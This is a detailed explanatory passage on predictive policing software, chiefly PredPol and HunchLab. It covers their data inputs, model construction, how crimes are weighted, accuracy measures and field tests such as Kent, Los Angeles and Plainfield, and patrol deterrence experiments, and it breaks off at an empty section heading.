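It is unclear how closely the commercial product followed the published formula. The patent describes the aftershock model in detail but states that other algorithms could replace it. The length of the data window is also unclear. The Los Angeles trials used 365 days and Santa Cruz several years, while *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives 180 days. The company may have changed the setting over time or between customers. A shorter window would make the background rate respond faster to real changes, but also to random variation.

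Another gap concerns crimes other than burglary. According to the patent, the program could model different types of crime separately or jointly, depending on whether the company believed that one type triggered another. The choice matters for a department such as Grass Valley's, which combined assaults with car accidents. In a joint model, a car accident could raise the forecast for a box just as an assault would. Separate models would avoid that, but the program could still add their probabilities to rank the boxes.

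*Optimal Intervention for Self-triggering Spatial Networks with Application to Urban Crime Analytics* (2025) fits the 2011 version of the published model to Los Angeles crime data. Studies like this can show how an aftershock model behaves, but not which settings PredPol used for a particular city.

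## HunchLab: a forecast built from many kinds of data

Police departments can give HunchLab, Azavea's program, the locations of bars, schools and bus stops, the school calendar and the weather forecast along with their crime records. The program estimates how much each one matters for each type of crime. It can use a new bar's address straight away, while PredPol's formula takes no account of the bar until someone reports a crime near it. Departments also set how important it is to prevent each type of crime, so two cities with the same crimes could get different maps.

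### From early warnings to forecasts

HunchLab grew out of an early-warning tool that became a company project around 2005, when the Philadelphia police and the US Attorney's office asked Azavea for a "Crime Spike Detector" to search new records each day for unusual clusters. According to Azavea's *HunchLab* (2014), a guide to the software for police departments, the company adapted a method for detecting disease outbreaks. The first commercial version, developed between 2008 and 2011, also included some simple forecasts. One predicted a city's total crime from the season and the day of the week, and users who saw it immediately asked Azavea to add weather and special events.

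Technical.ly's *Philly Police will be first big city cops to use Azavea's crime predicting software* lists Toledo, Ohio, and Tacoma, Washington, as early customers and puts the federal grants behind HunchLab at about $800,000. But sales were modest. Jeremy Heffner, who became HunchLab's product manager, then proposed a program designed mainly for forecasting. Azavea paid for it with its own money, and the first departments began trying HunchLab 2.0 in early 2014.

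Police in St. Louis County, Missouri, chose HunchLab partly because it could analyze businesses, churches and weather. It was also much cheaper than PredPol. The Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organisation, reported that Azavea quoted about $50,000 for a year of HunchLab and PredPol quoted roughly $200,000.

### What goes into the forecast

Crime records are the only input HunchLab requires, and Azavea asked for at least five years of them. Three of those years provide examples of each season, the year before them lets every example include the crimes of the previous twelve months, and the most recent records are for testing.

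| Input | How HunchLab can measure it | Why it might predict crime |
|---|---|---|
| Past crime | Counts in the cell over six periods, from 28 to 364 days | Some places have lasting features that make crime easy |
| Recent crime | Time since the last crime; trends over 3, 7 and 14 days | Near repeats |
| Surroundings | Distance to the nearest bar, school or transit stop, and how many there are nearby | Risk terrain modeling |
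| Targets | Numbers of residents, homes and vehicles | Routine activity theory |
| Guardianship | GPS tracks of patrol cars, or distance to police stations | Routine activity theory |
| Known offenders | How many there are and how near | Routine activity theory |
| Neighbourhood | Income, rents, vacant homes | Collective efficacy |
| Time | Hour, day of the week, season | People's routines repeat |
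| Events | Holidays, sports fixtures, school terms | Crowds bring offenders and targets together |
| Weather | Temperature, rain | Warm evenings bring people outdoors |

The time periods in the first two rows come from a version that police tested in Philadelphia. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) lists that version's variables, which did not include weather or events.

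HunchLab gives every cell in the city the same temperature, so weather alone can't change which cells rank highest for a type of crime. It can do so in combination with other inputs. If warm evenings bring more assaults near bars but not on quiet streets, cells with bars will rank higher on those evenings. For the same reason, Azavea suggested supplying the school calendar along with the locations of schools. A department needs such data for several past years and at least the next 48 hours, so it can use a weather forecast but not an unannounced street party.

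Some of the patterns in the data are hard to explain. According to The Marshall Project, Chicago had fewer aggravated assaults on windier days, and thieves in Philadelphia stole more cars near schools. A search through dozens of variables will almost certainly find some patterns that arose by chance, so the program has to test its models on records it did not use to build them.

### Risk terrain modeling

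The idea of forecasting from bars and bus stops comes from risk terrain modeling, which Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy of Rutgers University introduced in 2010. An analyst divides the city into cells and chooses features that earlier research has linked to a crime. For each type of feature, such as bars, the software records whether a cell is within a certain distance of a bar or in an area with many bars. A regression then selects the features and distances that best match past crimes and gives each a relative risk. If being near a bar doubles the expected number of robberies and being near a bus stop multiplies it by 1.5, a cell near both has three times the risk of a cell near neither.

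HunchLab combines the same kinds of measurement with its other data in a different model. In one of Azavea's examples, the risk of assault was higher within about 900 metres of a school.

Marchment and Gill's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk terrain modelling* (2021) pooled results from several studies and found that the riskiest 10% of cells contained almost half of later incidents. Crime is so concentrated that a plain map of past crimes would also do far better than chance, and the pooled figure is not a comparison of the two methods.

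In *Study of Crime Patterns Within the Built Environment*, Shukla, Johnson and Jones (2026) reviewed 29 studies of small places, many of them about alcohol outlets, schools or public transport. They found that such features affected crime fairly consistently, but they urge caution because some of their estimates rest on few studies.

It is harder to tell which feature matters on a particular corner. Wheeler, in *RTM Deep Learning Style*, warns that variable selection is "very volatile", because a model can swap one input for a closely related one and predict almost as well. If most of a city's bars are next to bus stops, the regression may select either bars or bus stops. A patrol car would go to the same corner either way. But Rutgers researchers have also persuaded officials in one city to board up vacant buildings linked to violent crime, which works only if the buildings are part of the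 cause.

### Data about offenders and neighbourhoods

Some optional inputs, such as the addresses of known offenders, raise concerns that the locations of bus stops do not. If a department supplies these addresses, a man who served a sentence for burglary years ago could raise the forecast for his street and bring more police patrols to him and his neighbours, even though nobody has reported a new crime there.

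Azavea's 2014 guide listed known offenders among HunchLab's possible inputs. After Azavea sold HunchLab, the company's founder, Robert Cheetham, wrote that its rules had excluded data about people, including arrests and criminal records. Azavea also said that no department had asked to use such data. Cheetham did not say when the company adopted the rules, so they may have come after the guide.

The neighbourhood data come from the census. The version in Philadelphia could use median income, median rent, and the shares of homes that were rented or vacant. The theory behind using these data is collective efficacy, the sociologist Robert Sampson's term for neighbours' trust in one another and willingness to step in when something is wrong. The census doesn't measure this, so Azavea proposed income and the share of renters as indicators. These are crude, because tenants who have known each other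 for years may trust one another more than homeowners who have never spoken.

Census figures of this kind describe groups of blocks, so they raise or lower the forecast for a whole neighbourhood and can't help the program distinguish a dangerous corner from a safe one nearby. In a city where income and race are closely related, the forecast could correlate with race even though the program has no racial variable. Azavea told the New York police that a department could leave these data out even if research suggested they were useful.

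Nobody seems to know how much income affected the forecasts in Philadelphia. HunchLab built a separate model for each type of crime. Ratcliffe and colleagues report that the log files showing which variables mattered were no longer available after the software changed owners.

### Building the trees

HunchLab trains its models on a table in which each row describes one cell during one hour, with the inputs as they stood at the time and the number of crimes that followed. In Upturn's example, Lincoln, Nebraska, has 12,000 cells, each 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so the table has about 312 million rows (12,000 × 26,000). Nearly all of them show no crimes. The program works with a sample of these rows, 4 million in the Lincoln example.

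The model consists of decision trees, which sort the rows by a series of yes-or-no questions. In Azavea's example, a tree first separates cells that had a crime in the past year from those that did not, then splits the first group by whether a crime occurred in the past week. Rows with the same answers receive the same estimate.

The program builds each later tree to predict the errors of the trees before it. Suppose the first tree puts the chance of an assault at 0.2% an hour in every cell that had one last week. If the recorded rate is 0.5% near bars on Friday nights and 0.1% on Tuesday mornings, the second tree can raise the Friday estimate and lower the Tuesday one. A third tree corrects some of the errors that remain. For each tree, the program draws a new random sample and gives more weight to the rows that earlier trees got wrong. Statisticians call this method stochastic gradient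 boosting.

After several hundred trees, the model contains tens of thousands of rules. A person can work through PredPol's published formula by hand for a single cell, but nobody could check HunchLab's forecast that way. Azavea instead gave departments charts showing how much each input affected the forecast.

With enough trees, a model would fit its training data almost perfectly, including burglaries that happened on a particular night by chance. HunchLab uses cross-validation to decide how many trees to keep. In Upturn's example, it divides the 4 million rows into four groups of a million and builds a model from three of them. It then tests the model on the fourth group, using only the first tree, then the first two, and so on. It repeats this several times with different rows held back.

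Adding trees keeps reducing the errors on the rows used to build the model, but errors on the held-back rows fall for a while and then rise, because the later trees are fitting random variation. Upturn describes a 250-tree model that did best on the held-back rows with about 125 trees. Once the program has found the best number of trees, it builds a new model of that size from all 4 million rows.

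### From probabilities to expected counts

The trees estimate the chance that a cell will have at least one crime. A second model converts this chance into an expected number of crimes, using the Poisson distribution. The chance and the expected number differ noticeably only in very busy cells, where a 30% chance corresponds to 0.36 expected crimes.

The second model is more useful for correcting consistent errors, which is called calibration. If the trees predicted 110 burglaries over all the past Tuesdays and only 100 happened, calibration would lower the Tuesday forecasts by about 9%. These errors matter because HunchLab adds together its forecasts for different crimes. If its robbery forecasts were twice as high as they should be, robbery would count for twice as much as the department intended. The errors would matter less if HunchLab only ranked cells for one crime, because lowering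 every forecast by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged.

Before training, the program sets aside the most recent crimes for a final test. Upturn says this period is 28 days, but Azavea told the New York police it was 90. The company may have changed the setting or varied it by customer. The longer period is a better test for rare crimes. A city with one homicide a week would have about four in 28 days, which is too few to judge a forecast by, and about 13 in 90 days.

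In this test, HunchLab compares its forecasts with six simpler ones like those an analyst could make by hand, including maps of crime over the last week and the last year. PredPol's trials lacked the comparison with a yearly map. According to Upturn, if HunchLab failed to beat these simple forecasts, Azavea took that as a sign that something was wrong, perhaps with the data. After the test, HunchLab rebuilds the most accurate model with the latest crimes included.

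### Choosing where to patrol

HunchLab calls its patrol areas "missions". To choose them, it gives each cell a score for the coming shift:

score = Σ (expected count × severity weight × patrol efficacy)

The sum runs over every type of crime the department has chosen to include. The severity weight is how important the department thinks it is to prevent one such crime, and patrol efficacy is the share of these crimes it believes a patrol can prevent. Take a cell beside a railway station, with invented figures:

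| Crime | Expected count | Severity weight | Patrol efficacy | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.02 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Burglary | 0.03 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Total | 0.05 | | | 0.127 |

Burglary is the more likely crime here, but robbery makes up 79% of the score. HunchLab colours each mission by its main risk, so officers would see this one in the colour for robbery.

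A residential street with a forecast of 0.002 robberies and 0.10 burglaries has a score of 0.010 + 0.090 = 0.100. The street has about twice as many expected crimes as the station, but the station has the higher score and would get the patrol car. If the department lowered the severity of robbery from 10 to 5, the same forecasts would give the station a score of 0.077 and the street 0.095, and the car would go to the street. The two places change order at a robbery severity of 7.

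The score uses only the product of severity and efficacy, so an error in one has the same effect as a proportional error in the other. A department that thinks patrols prevent half of all robberies, when they prevent a quarter, will send its cars to the same places as if it had doubled the severity of robbery. Few departments have good evidence for their efficacy settings, even though these look factual.

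Departments can also leave out crimes that a patrol car is unlikely to prevent. Azavea described separating domestic incidents from other assaults, and street-level burglaries from those on the upper floors of tall buildings.

HunchLab divides each area's score by the patrol effort it needs, then selects as many areas as the available cars can cover. It combines adjacent cells with the same main crime into one mission. Departments can override this ranking. St. Louis County, for example, asked for two boxes in every patrol area, rich or poor. This spread police attention more evenly, but a box in a quiet suburb could then replace a riskier one elsewhere.

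In Philadelphia, Azavea also varied its selection of the highest-scoring cells slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same places was boring. This made the forecasts less accurate, but Ratcliffe and colleagues accepted that in the hope that officers would keep visiting the cells.

### Where the weights come from

Azavea told the New York police that deciding how much more important it is to prevent one crime than another is "a rather moral question". The company let each department set these weights, but described two common sources for them.

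One way to weight crimes is by their cost to society, using estimates such as those published by the RAND Corporation. These weights are fairly easy to defend in public, but estimates exist only for major crimes and depend on whose costs are counted. Wheeler (2020), in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*, cites an estimate that police in Texas typically spend about $8,000 in labour on an aggravated assault. A department that used such figures as weights would be trying to save its own money and would give no weight to the victim's injuries.

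The other source is sentencing guidelines, which Jerry Ratcliffe has proposed as a measure of harm. They cover every offence and reflect a public decision about how serious each one is. They also reflect whatever lawmakers were worried about at the time. If a state has very long sentences for selling drugs, the weights will send more patrols to drug markets, even if people who live nearby care more about robbery.

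Azavea also argued that sentencing weights could reduce imprisonment, because they would send patrols where preventing crime would avoid the most prison time. That works only if the patrols prevent crimes. If officers mostly make arrests instead, the weights will send them where arrests lead to the longest sentences.

St. Louis County shows how the choices can turn out in practice. The Marshall Project published the share of the overall risk score that came from several of the crimes there:

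| Crime | Share of overall risk score |
|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 18.5% |
| Gun crime | About 16.5% |
| Drunk driving | 10% |
| Trespassing | About 10% |
| Homicide | 0.66% |

Homicide's share is small, probably because homicides are rare enough to offset even a high severity weight. Gun crime included aggravated assaults with a firearm, so a shooting may have counted in both categories.

Trespassing and drunk driving are more surprising, because Sergeant Colby Dolly, who set up the program, had asked Azavea to predict only serious felonies that lead to 911 calls. He wanted to avoid concerns about racially disproportionate policing. Trespassing is usually a minor offence, and police find many drunk drivers by stopping them. Together the two counted for about thirty times as much as homicide. Dolly did leave out drug possession, but the rest of the list doesn't fit his description very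 well.

### Whether other data make a forecast more robust

Azavea's main argument for using more than crime records is that patrols distort those records. If officers prevent robberies outside a bar, the count there falls, and a program that relies on counts will rate the corner as safer and send the patrol elsewhere. A program whose data includes the bar should continue to rate the corner as risky, because the bar and the reason for the robberies are still there.

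The argument is sound within limits. Suppose a city has 100 cells with a bar, each with 10 assaults a year, and patrols cut the number to 5 in each of 20 cells. A forecast from past counts would predict 5 assaults in each of those 20 cells, even though each would return to 10 without the patrols. A forecast based only on the presence of a bar would use the average of all 100 cells, which is (20 × 5 + 80 × 10) ÷ 100 = 9. This is much closer to the 10 assaults each cell would have without patrols.

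But the program still learns how dangerous bars are from recorded crime. Suppose the patrols prevent nothing, and officers instead discover 5 additional minor assaults a year in each of the 20 cells. The recorded count in each of those cells rises to 15, and the average for all cells with bars rises to 11. The forecast for the patrolled cells is now too high by 1 instead of 5, but the forecast for the other 80 cells is also too high by 1, even though no officer has been there.

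The improvement also depends on having many similar places without patrols. If police patrolled all 100 cells and found the additional assaults in each, the average would be 15, and forecasting from bars would correct nothing. HunchLab uses past counts as well as bars, so its real forecasts would fall between those in the example.

Neighbourhood data can increase the forecast's errors when victims in some areas rarely call the police. If people in poor districts report a smaller share of burglaries, a model that includes income may associate low income with lower risk and reduce the forecast in every poor district. The final test would not expose this mistake, nor would any other check against later records. If police instead record more minor offences in poor districts because they patrol there more, the model would associate low income with higher risk.

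Risk terrain modeling uses the locations of past crimes to estimate which features matter, as the Canadian brief *Risk Terrain Modeling (RTM)*, from CAN-SEBP, explains. Some researchers have been too optimistic about the method. *Quantifying the Effect of Socio-Economic Predictors and Built Environment on Mental Health* (2022) describes how biased police records can increase racial bias in forecasts, then presents risk terrain modeling as a "natural solution." *Predictive Crime Mapping* describes the method as "focusing not on the crime distribution itself" but on how conducive places are to crime.

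Another objection concerns what counts as a risk. *Latency, uncertainty, contagion*, a critique based partly on interviews with developers and police, notes that newer software directs officers to places with "environmental risk factors" such as bars, transit stops and mental health facilities. A clinic with no crime of its own could get more patrols because police had recorded crimes near other clinics, and its patients might find a police car outside whenever they came for treatment.

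A more direct remedy would be to give the model data on where police have been. Azavea listed the GPS tracks of patrol cars as a possible input, but Philadelphia's cars had no tracking devices at the time of the test, so the program used the locations of police stations instead. Even good tracking data would need careful handling, because police go where they expect crime, and a simple model could make patrols look like a cause of it.

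A department's choice of which crimes to predict probably matters more than how many other data sets it adds. Azavea said that crime records alone could produce reasonably accurate models. Cheetham's rules also called for forecasts based on crimes reported by the public, not on arrests or other police activity. This would remove most officer-discovered offences from the training data. However, Ensign and Friedler (2017) found in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that using reported crimes can weaken a feedback loop without eliminating it. St. Louis County's forecasts of drunk driving suggest that departments did not always follow Cheetham's rule.

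## How accurate the forecasts are

Published accuracy figures for PredPol range from less than 1% to almost 10%, and the same forecasts can score at both ends of that range. In Plainfield, New Jersey, PredPol's boxes contained 10% of the crimes they were meant to predict, but fewer than 0.5% of the predictions were correct. The figures differ because the first is a percentage of crimes and the second is a percentage of predictions.

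### How to score a forecast

"Hit rate" can mean either the share of crimes that fell in the boxes (recall) or the share of boxes in which a crime fell (precision). The predictive accuracy index (PAI) divides the share of crimes in the boxes by the share of land the boxes cover, so boxes placed at random would score about 1.

Suppose a department divides a city into 10,000 equal cells and selects 100 of them for a shift. Victims report 20 burglaries during the shift, and two of these happened in selected cells, each in a different one.

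| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crimes that fell in boxes | 2 ÷ 20 | 10% |
| Share of boxes in which a crime fell | 2 ÷ 100 | 2% |
| PAI | 10% ÷ 1% | 10 |

This forecast did ten times better than chance, even though 98% of its boxes had no burglary. Because there were only 20 burglaries and 100 boxes, even a perfect forecast would have been right about at most 20% of its boxes.

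A department can raise its PAI by covering less of the city. If the department had kept only its ten highest-ranked boxes, and one of the two burglaries had fallen in them, the share of crimes that fell inside boxes would have dropped to 5%. The share of boxes with a burglary would have risen to 10%, and the PAI to 50.

Adding empty land to the map also raises the PAI. If the map included another 10,000 cells of farmland with no crime, the original 100 boxes would cover 0.5% of the land instead of 1%, and the PAI would double to 20, even though officers would go to the same places.

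The prediction efficiency index (PEI) avoids this problem by comparing a forecast with the best one possible in hindsight. It divides the number of crimes in the forecast boxes by the largest number that boxes covering the same total area could have contained. *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices and An Improvement* (White, Hunt and Green, 2023) lists four main measures in use, including the PAI and PEI.

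### Silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

Patrols can distort any of these scores. If a burglar sees a patrol car in a box and goes home, a correct forecast counts as a miss. If officers in a box discover an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the forecast counts as a hit. It is therefore best to measure accuracy when officers don't know where the boxes are, which Mohler and colleagues call a silent test.

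The researchers tested the program in two divisions of Kent Police, Maidstone and Sevenoaks, on 58 days in early 2013. The program and a police analyst each chose twenty boxes per division for every 12-hour shift, and no officer received either map. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, officers received one of the two maps each day, chosen at random. The researchers scored the program on the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map, and the analyst on the 117 days when they had the program's. This test was slightly weaker than the one in Kent because about 9% of the boxes were on both maps.

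The table shows the share of crimes that fell in the boxes. It also includes results for simple maps that the researchers made afterwards by ranking cells by how many crimes they had in the previous three or seven days.

| Division | Program | Analyst | 7-day map | 3-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
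| Southwest | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The program's PAI was 85.2 in Maidstone and 3.5 in Southwest, although the share of crimes it predicted was only about twice as high in Maidstone. Most of the difference comes from land area. Maidstone covers 393 square kilometres and Southwest 34, so twenty boxes covered a far smaller share of Maidstone.

The program did better than the analyst in all three places. Mohler and colleagues used one-tailed tests, checking only whether the program was better, which gives half the P-value of an ordinary two-tailed test. The published counts give one-tailed P-values of 0.031 for Maidstone, 0.018 for Sevenoaks and 0.001 for Southwest. The paper prints 0.041 for Sevenoaks and two different values for Southwest, which look like misprints. On a two-tailed test, Maidstone's value would be 0.063, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the other two would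 still be below it.

These tests also treat each crime as independent. If thieves hit one car park repeatedly and the program kept a box there, several of its successes would come from one good choice. But the program also outperformed the analysts in the two other Los Angeles divisions, where officers saw the boxes, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

Two of the researchers were co-founders of PredPol and had a financial interest in the result. They would have had difficulty influencing the scoring, because the boxes were set before each shift and the crimes came from police records. They had more freedom in choosing what to compare the program with.

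In Southwest, the analyst's boxes contained 20 of 933 crimes, and the 7-day map would have contained 27. That difference may be due to chance, but the program was being compared with an analyst who did no better than a simple weekly count. A plain count over 365 days, the period the program used, would have been a fairer comparison.

A map based on a year of crimes would probably have done much better than the weekly map. Southwest had about 1,500 cells and eight of the relevant crimes a day, or 56 a week, so many of the twenty boxes on a weekly map would have to come from cells tied at one crime each. A year would bring about 2,900 crimes, or an average of two per cell, enough to distinguish a street with twelve from a street with three. The 7-day map also beat the 3-day map in all three divisions, which is what we would expect if longer records help. The program beat the analysts in the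 trial, but that doesn't show that the aftershock formula was the reason.

### Plainfield

The lowest accuracy figures come from The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Reporters had found PredPol's predictions for dozens of cities on an unsecured server, and Plainfield's police gave them crime reports and patrol records. Officers had visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences because the department had never used the software to direct patrols. Plainfield was therefore close to an unplanned silent test, in which police do not act on the forecasts.

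The Markup removed the visited boxes and checked the remaining 23,631 predictions, made between 25 February and 18 December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type during the shift and within a square 600 feet (about 180 metres) wide. PredPol's own boxes were slightly less than 500 feet wide, so a crime just outside a box could still count. A burglary in a box predicted for robbery counted as a miss.

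| Predicted crime | Predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes correctly predicted | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All types, including car theft and gun crime | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | Under 0.5% |

The reporters also tried counting any crime as a match, which raised the figure to 18%. They describe this as a share of predictions, but it is more likely a share of crimes, because 18% of the predictions would be more than 4,200 and Plainfield had only 3,066 crime reports in the period.

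PredPol, by then called Geolitica, did not reply when The Markup sent it its findings and method. The company's website quoted a Plainfield police sergeant who said a robbery had happened ten feet from a predicted location. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), a captain in the same department said he wasn't familiar with the incident.

The percentages are low mainly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with roughly one relevant crime a day. Even if every one of the 336 crimes had fallen in exactly one predicted box, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been right. The median for the other 37 departments in The Markup's files was 107 predictions a day, and Niles, Illinois, had 231 with about half of Plainfield's population. When police in Elgin, Illinois, told the company that officers had doubts about the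 software, the company warned that it "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

The Markup concluded that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That judgment seems too harsh for robbery and assault. About nine boxes were active for these crimes at any one time. At the 600-foot size, they covered roughly 2% of Plainfield's area of about six square miles. Random boxes would have contained about three of the 139 crimes, while PredPol's contained 20. For burglary, random boxes would have contained about four and PredPol's contained eight, a difference that could be due to chance. The Markup did not test a simple count of past crimes, which might have matched PredPol's result for either group of crimes.

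The Plainfield figure is still a fair measure of how officers would have spent their time. If they had visited every burglary box, they would have made more than 1,200 visits for each burglary that the software correctly predicted. To be sure of being there when the crime happened, they would have had to stay for the whole shift on each visit. Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that these shift-long prediction windows were a flaw, because the software was meant to put officers in the right place at the right time.

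Plainfield's 0.5% and Los Angeles's 4.7% are not comparable, because the first is a share of predictions and the second is a share of crimes. Mohler and colleagues did not report the share of boxes with a crime, but their counts give a rough estimate. In Southwest, 40 boxes a day for 117 days makes 4,680 boxes, and 46 crimes fell in them, or about one crime per 100 boxes.

| Test | Share of crimes that fell in boxes | Share of boxes in which a crime fell |
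|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | About 2.6% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | About 1.7% |
| Southwest | 4.7% | About 1% |
| Plainfield | 10% | Under 0.5% |

Plainfield has the best result in one column and the worst in the other. Even within a column, the figures are not quite comparable. In Southwest, a box counted as a success if any of three property crimes occurred in it, while in Plainfield the crime had to be of the predicted type. Plainfield's boxes may also have covered more of the city.

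### Complex models and simple counts

A police department deciding whether to buy a forecasting program needs to know whether a spreadsheet of past crimes would work as well. Researchers have tested this more directly with other models. In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek made long-term forecasts of robberies in Dallas for cells 200 feet (about 60 metres) wide. Their machine-learning model was far more accurate than risk terrain modeling or a density map, but only slightly more accurate than a count of past robberies.

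The simple count also did much better than risk terrain modeling. Wheeler explains that risk terrain modeling gives every subway entrance the same added risk, although only a few have a lot of crime. A count of past robberies distinguishes the dangerous entrances from the safe ones, even if nobody knows why they differ.

The largest public comparison of crime forecasts was the National Institute of Justice's competition in Portland, Oregon. Entrants received five years of calls to the police and had to submit their forecasts by 28 February 2017, before any of the crimes had happened. They forecast calls about burglary, street crime and car theft, as well as all calls together. According to Amstat News (2018), the competition had five forecast periods, from one week to three months, and separate contests for students, small teams and large businesses. Each forecast could cover between 0.25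 and 0.75 of the city's roughly 148 square miles.

No single method won every category. The National Institute of Justice gave separate prizes for PAI and PEI, and different teams often won them for the same crime and period. HunchLab's Jeremy Heffner won two of the 40 prizes for large businesses. In the student contest, all four entrants tied for the one-week and two-week burglary prizes, and eight small teams shared one of the one-week burglary prizes. So few burglaries happen in a week in the small area a forecast covers that it is hard to tell from the scores whether a forecast was good or just lucky.

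Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues won nine of the 40 prizes for large businesses. *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods* (2018) describes how they combined density maps from several past periods with a more elaborate statistical model. They then tried many settings, such as the size and angle of the cells and how far the predicted risk extended from each crime, and kept those that had worked best in earlier years.

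In a comparison made after the competition, this model did better than a standard density map with conventional settings in 18 of the 20 forecasts, and scored 0.16 higher on the PEI on average. The standard map did better only in forecasts of burglary over two and three months. Removing the elaborate part of the model and keeping only the tuned density maps lowered the average score by 0.05. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from giving a simple method several past periods of data and better settings.

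Forecasts were much more accurate for common crimes than for rare ones. For all calls together, the best one-week forecast scored almost 0.9 on the PEI, where 1 is perfect, and the best longer forecasts reached 0.97. The mistakes were also small. Flaxman and colleagues describe a one-month forecast that chose a cell with 39 calls over one with 44. Burglary was much harder to forecast, and its best scores hardly improved over longer periods.

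In *A Theory-Driven Algorithm for Real-Time Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, Lee, O and Eck used Excel to forecast crime hot spots in Portland and Cincinnati. They looked for places where crime was consistently high and adjusted for the number of crimes in the preceding months. They report high accuracy in both cities and suggest reconsidering more complicated models. A crime analyst could check every step of such a forecast, which is an advantage even if another model is slightly more accurate.

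Newer machine-learning studies often omit this comparison. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025), Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli predicted crime in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia twelve hours ahead. They gave a neural network the previous two or fourteen days of crime records, census data and mobile phone movements. With all three kinds of data, the network flagged more than 65% of the cells where a crime then happened, but crimes happened in fewer than 10% of the cells it flagged.

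Those figures look much better than PredPol's, but the cells were nearly nine times as large, and there was no limit on how many the network could flag. In Baltimore, about 2% of cells had a crime in a typical half-day, so catching 65% of those cells at a precision of 10% means flagging 0.65 × 2% ÷ 10%, or 13% of the city. The researchers also left out samples with very little crime, which probably raised the precision. Counting a crime in any neighbouring cell as a success raised the precision to about 50%, but an officer would then have to watch nine cells, or 1.8 square kilometres.

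The phone data improved the network's combined score for recall and precision by only about 2% when the network used fourteen days of records. Albors Zumel and colleagues found that the network beat three other statistical and machine-learning models, but they did not compare it with a map of the past year's crime. Their study therefore can't show whether a department would gain anything by replacing such a map with the network.

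Some new models predict crime for areas too large to patrol. *Learning A Universal Crime Predictor with Knowledge-guided Hypernetworks* (2025) forecasts daily crime in squares three kilometres wide, each as large as 400 PredPol boxes. Weak comparisons are also a wider problem in forecasting events across space and time. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (2026), Martin, Heilig and colleagues examined widely used tests of such forecasting models and found that the choice of simple baseline affects the apparent ranking of complex models.

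The closest available substitute for the comparison missing from the Los Angeles trials is a simulation of Baltimore. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) tested PredPol's published formula against density maps of crime from the past month and the past year. Each method ran for 300 simulated days in eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and the assumptions about reporting. PredPol's formula had the highest average accuracy in seven scenarios, but on the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six.

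Accuracy here meant the share of crimes that simulated officers detected in their neighbourhood, not the share that fell in small boxes. The simulated patrols changed the records that each method used the next day, so the results partly reflect how each method's patrols affected its later forecasts. The one-month map was the least accurate in six scenarios, which fits the poor results of the 3-day and 7-day maps in Southwest. PredPol's lead there would probably have been much smaller against a one-year map.

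## Whether patrolling predicted places prevents crime

Criminologists were testing whether patrols deter crime decades before police had forecasting software. They chose the hotspots in most of their experiments from past crime records, so the results show what officers can achieve in a high-crime place, however it was found. To test whether software finds better places than an analyst does, trials in Los Angeles and in Shreveport, Louisiana, sent officers to places chosen by a statistical model or by conventional crime mapping.

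### Patrols in ordinary hotspots

The belief that visible patrols deter crime goes back to Beccaria and Bentham, according to *Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment*, but early experiments gave it little support. In 1972 and 1973, George Kelling and colleagues at the Police Foundation, a research organisation, divided 15 police beats in Kansas City, Missouri, into three groups of five. Police doubled or tripled routine patrols in one group, left them unchanged in another, and stopped them in the third, where cars came only to answer calls. Crime did not differ significantly between the groups. In Newark, New Jersey, foot patrols made residents feel safer but had no effect on crime, according to WHYY's *The police experiment that changed what we know about foot patrol*.

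Mohler and colleagues attribute such results to the uneven distribution of crime. An officer who drives around a beat at random spends most of the time on streets where no crime was going to happen, so even tripling patrols adds little police time at the few addresses where it might prevent crime.

Lawrence Sherman and the criminologist David Weisburd tested a more concentrated patrol in Minneapolis. They identified 110 hotspots, each a small cluster of addresses, and chose half at random to receive three hours of patrol a day. Police struggled to provide that much, but the chosen hotspots still got about twice as much patrol as the others. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% relative to the other hotspots, and observers saw about half as much disorder.

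The Philadelphia foot patrol experiment of 2009 used far more officers. Ratcliffe and his colleagues paired 120 violent hotspots by their past crime and chose one of each pair at random. New recruits then walked the 60 chosen areas for 16 hours a day, five days a week. After 12 weeks, these areas had 23% less violent crime than the areas without patrols. The researchers estimated that, after allowing for some crimes that moved nearby, the patrols had prevented 53 violent crimes. The recruits provided about 57,600 hours of coverage, or nearly 1,100 hours for each crime prevented. A department with a class of new recruits might accept that ratio, but few departments could maintain this level of patrol all year.

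### What the reviews found

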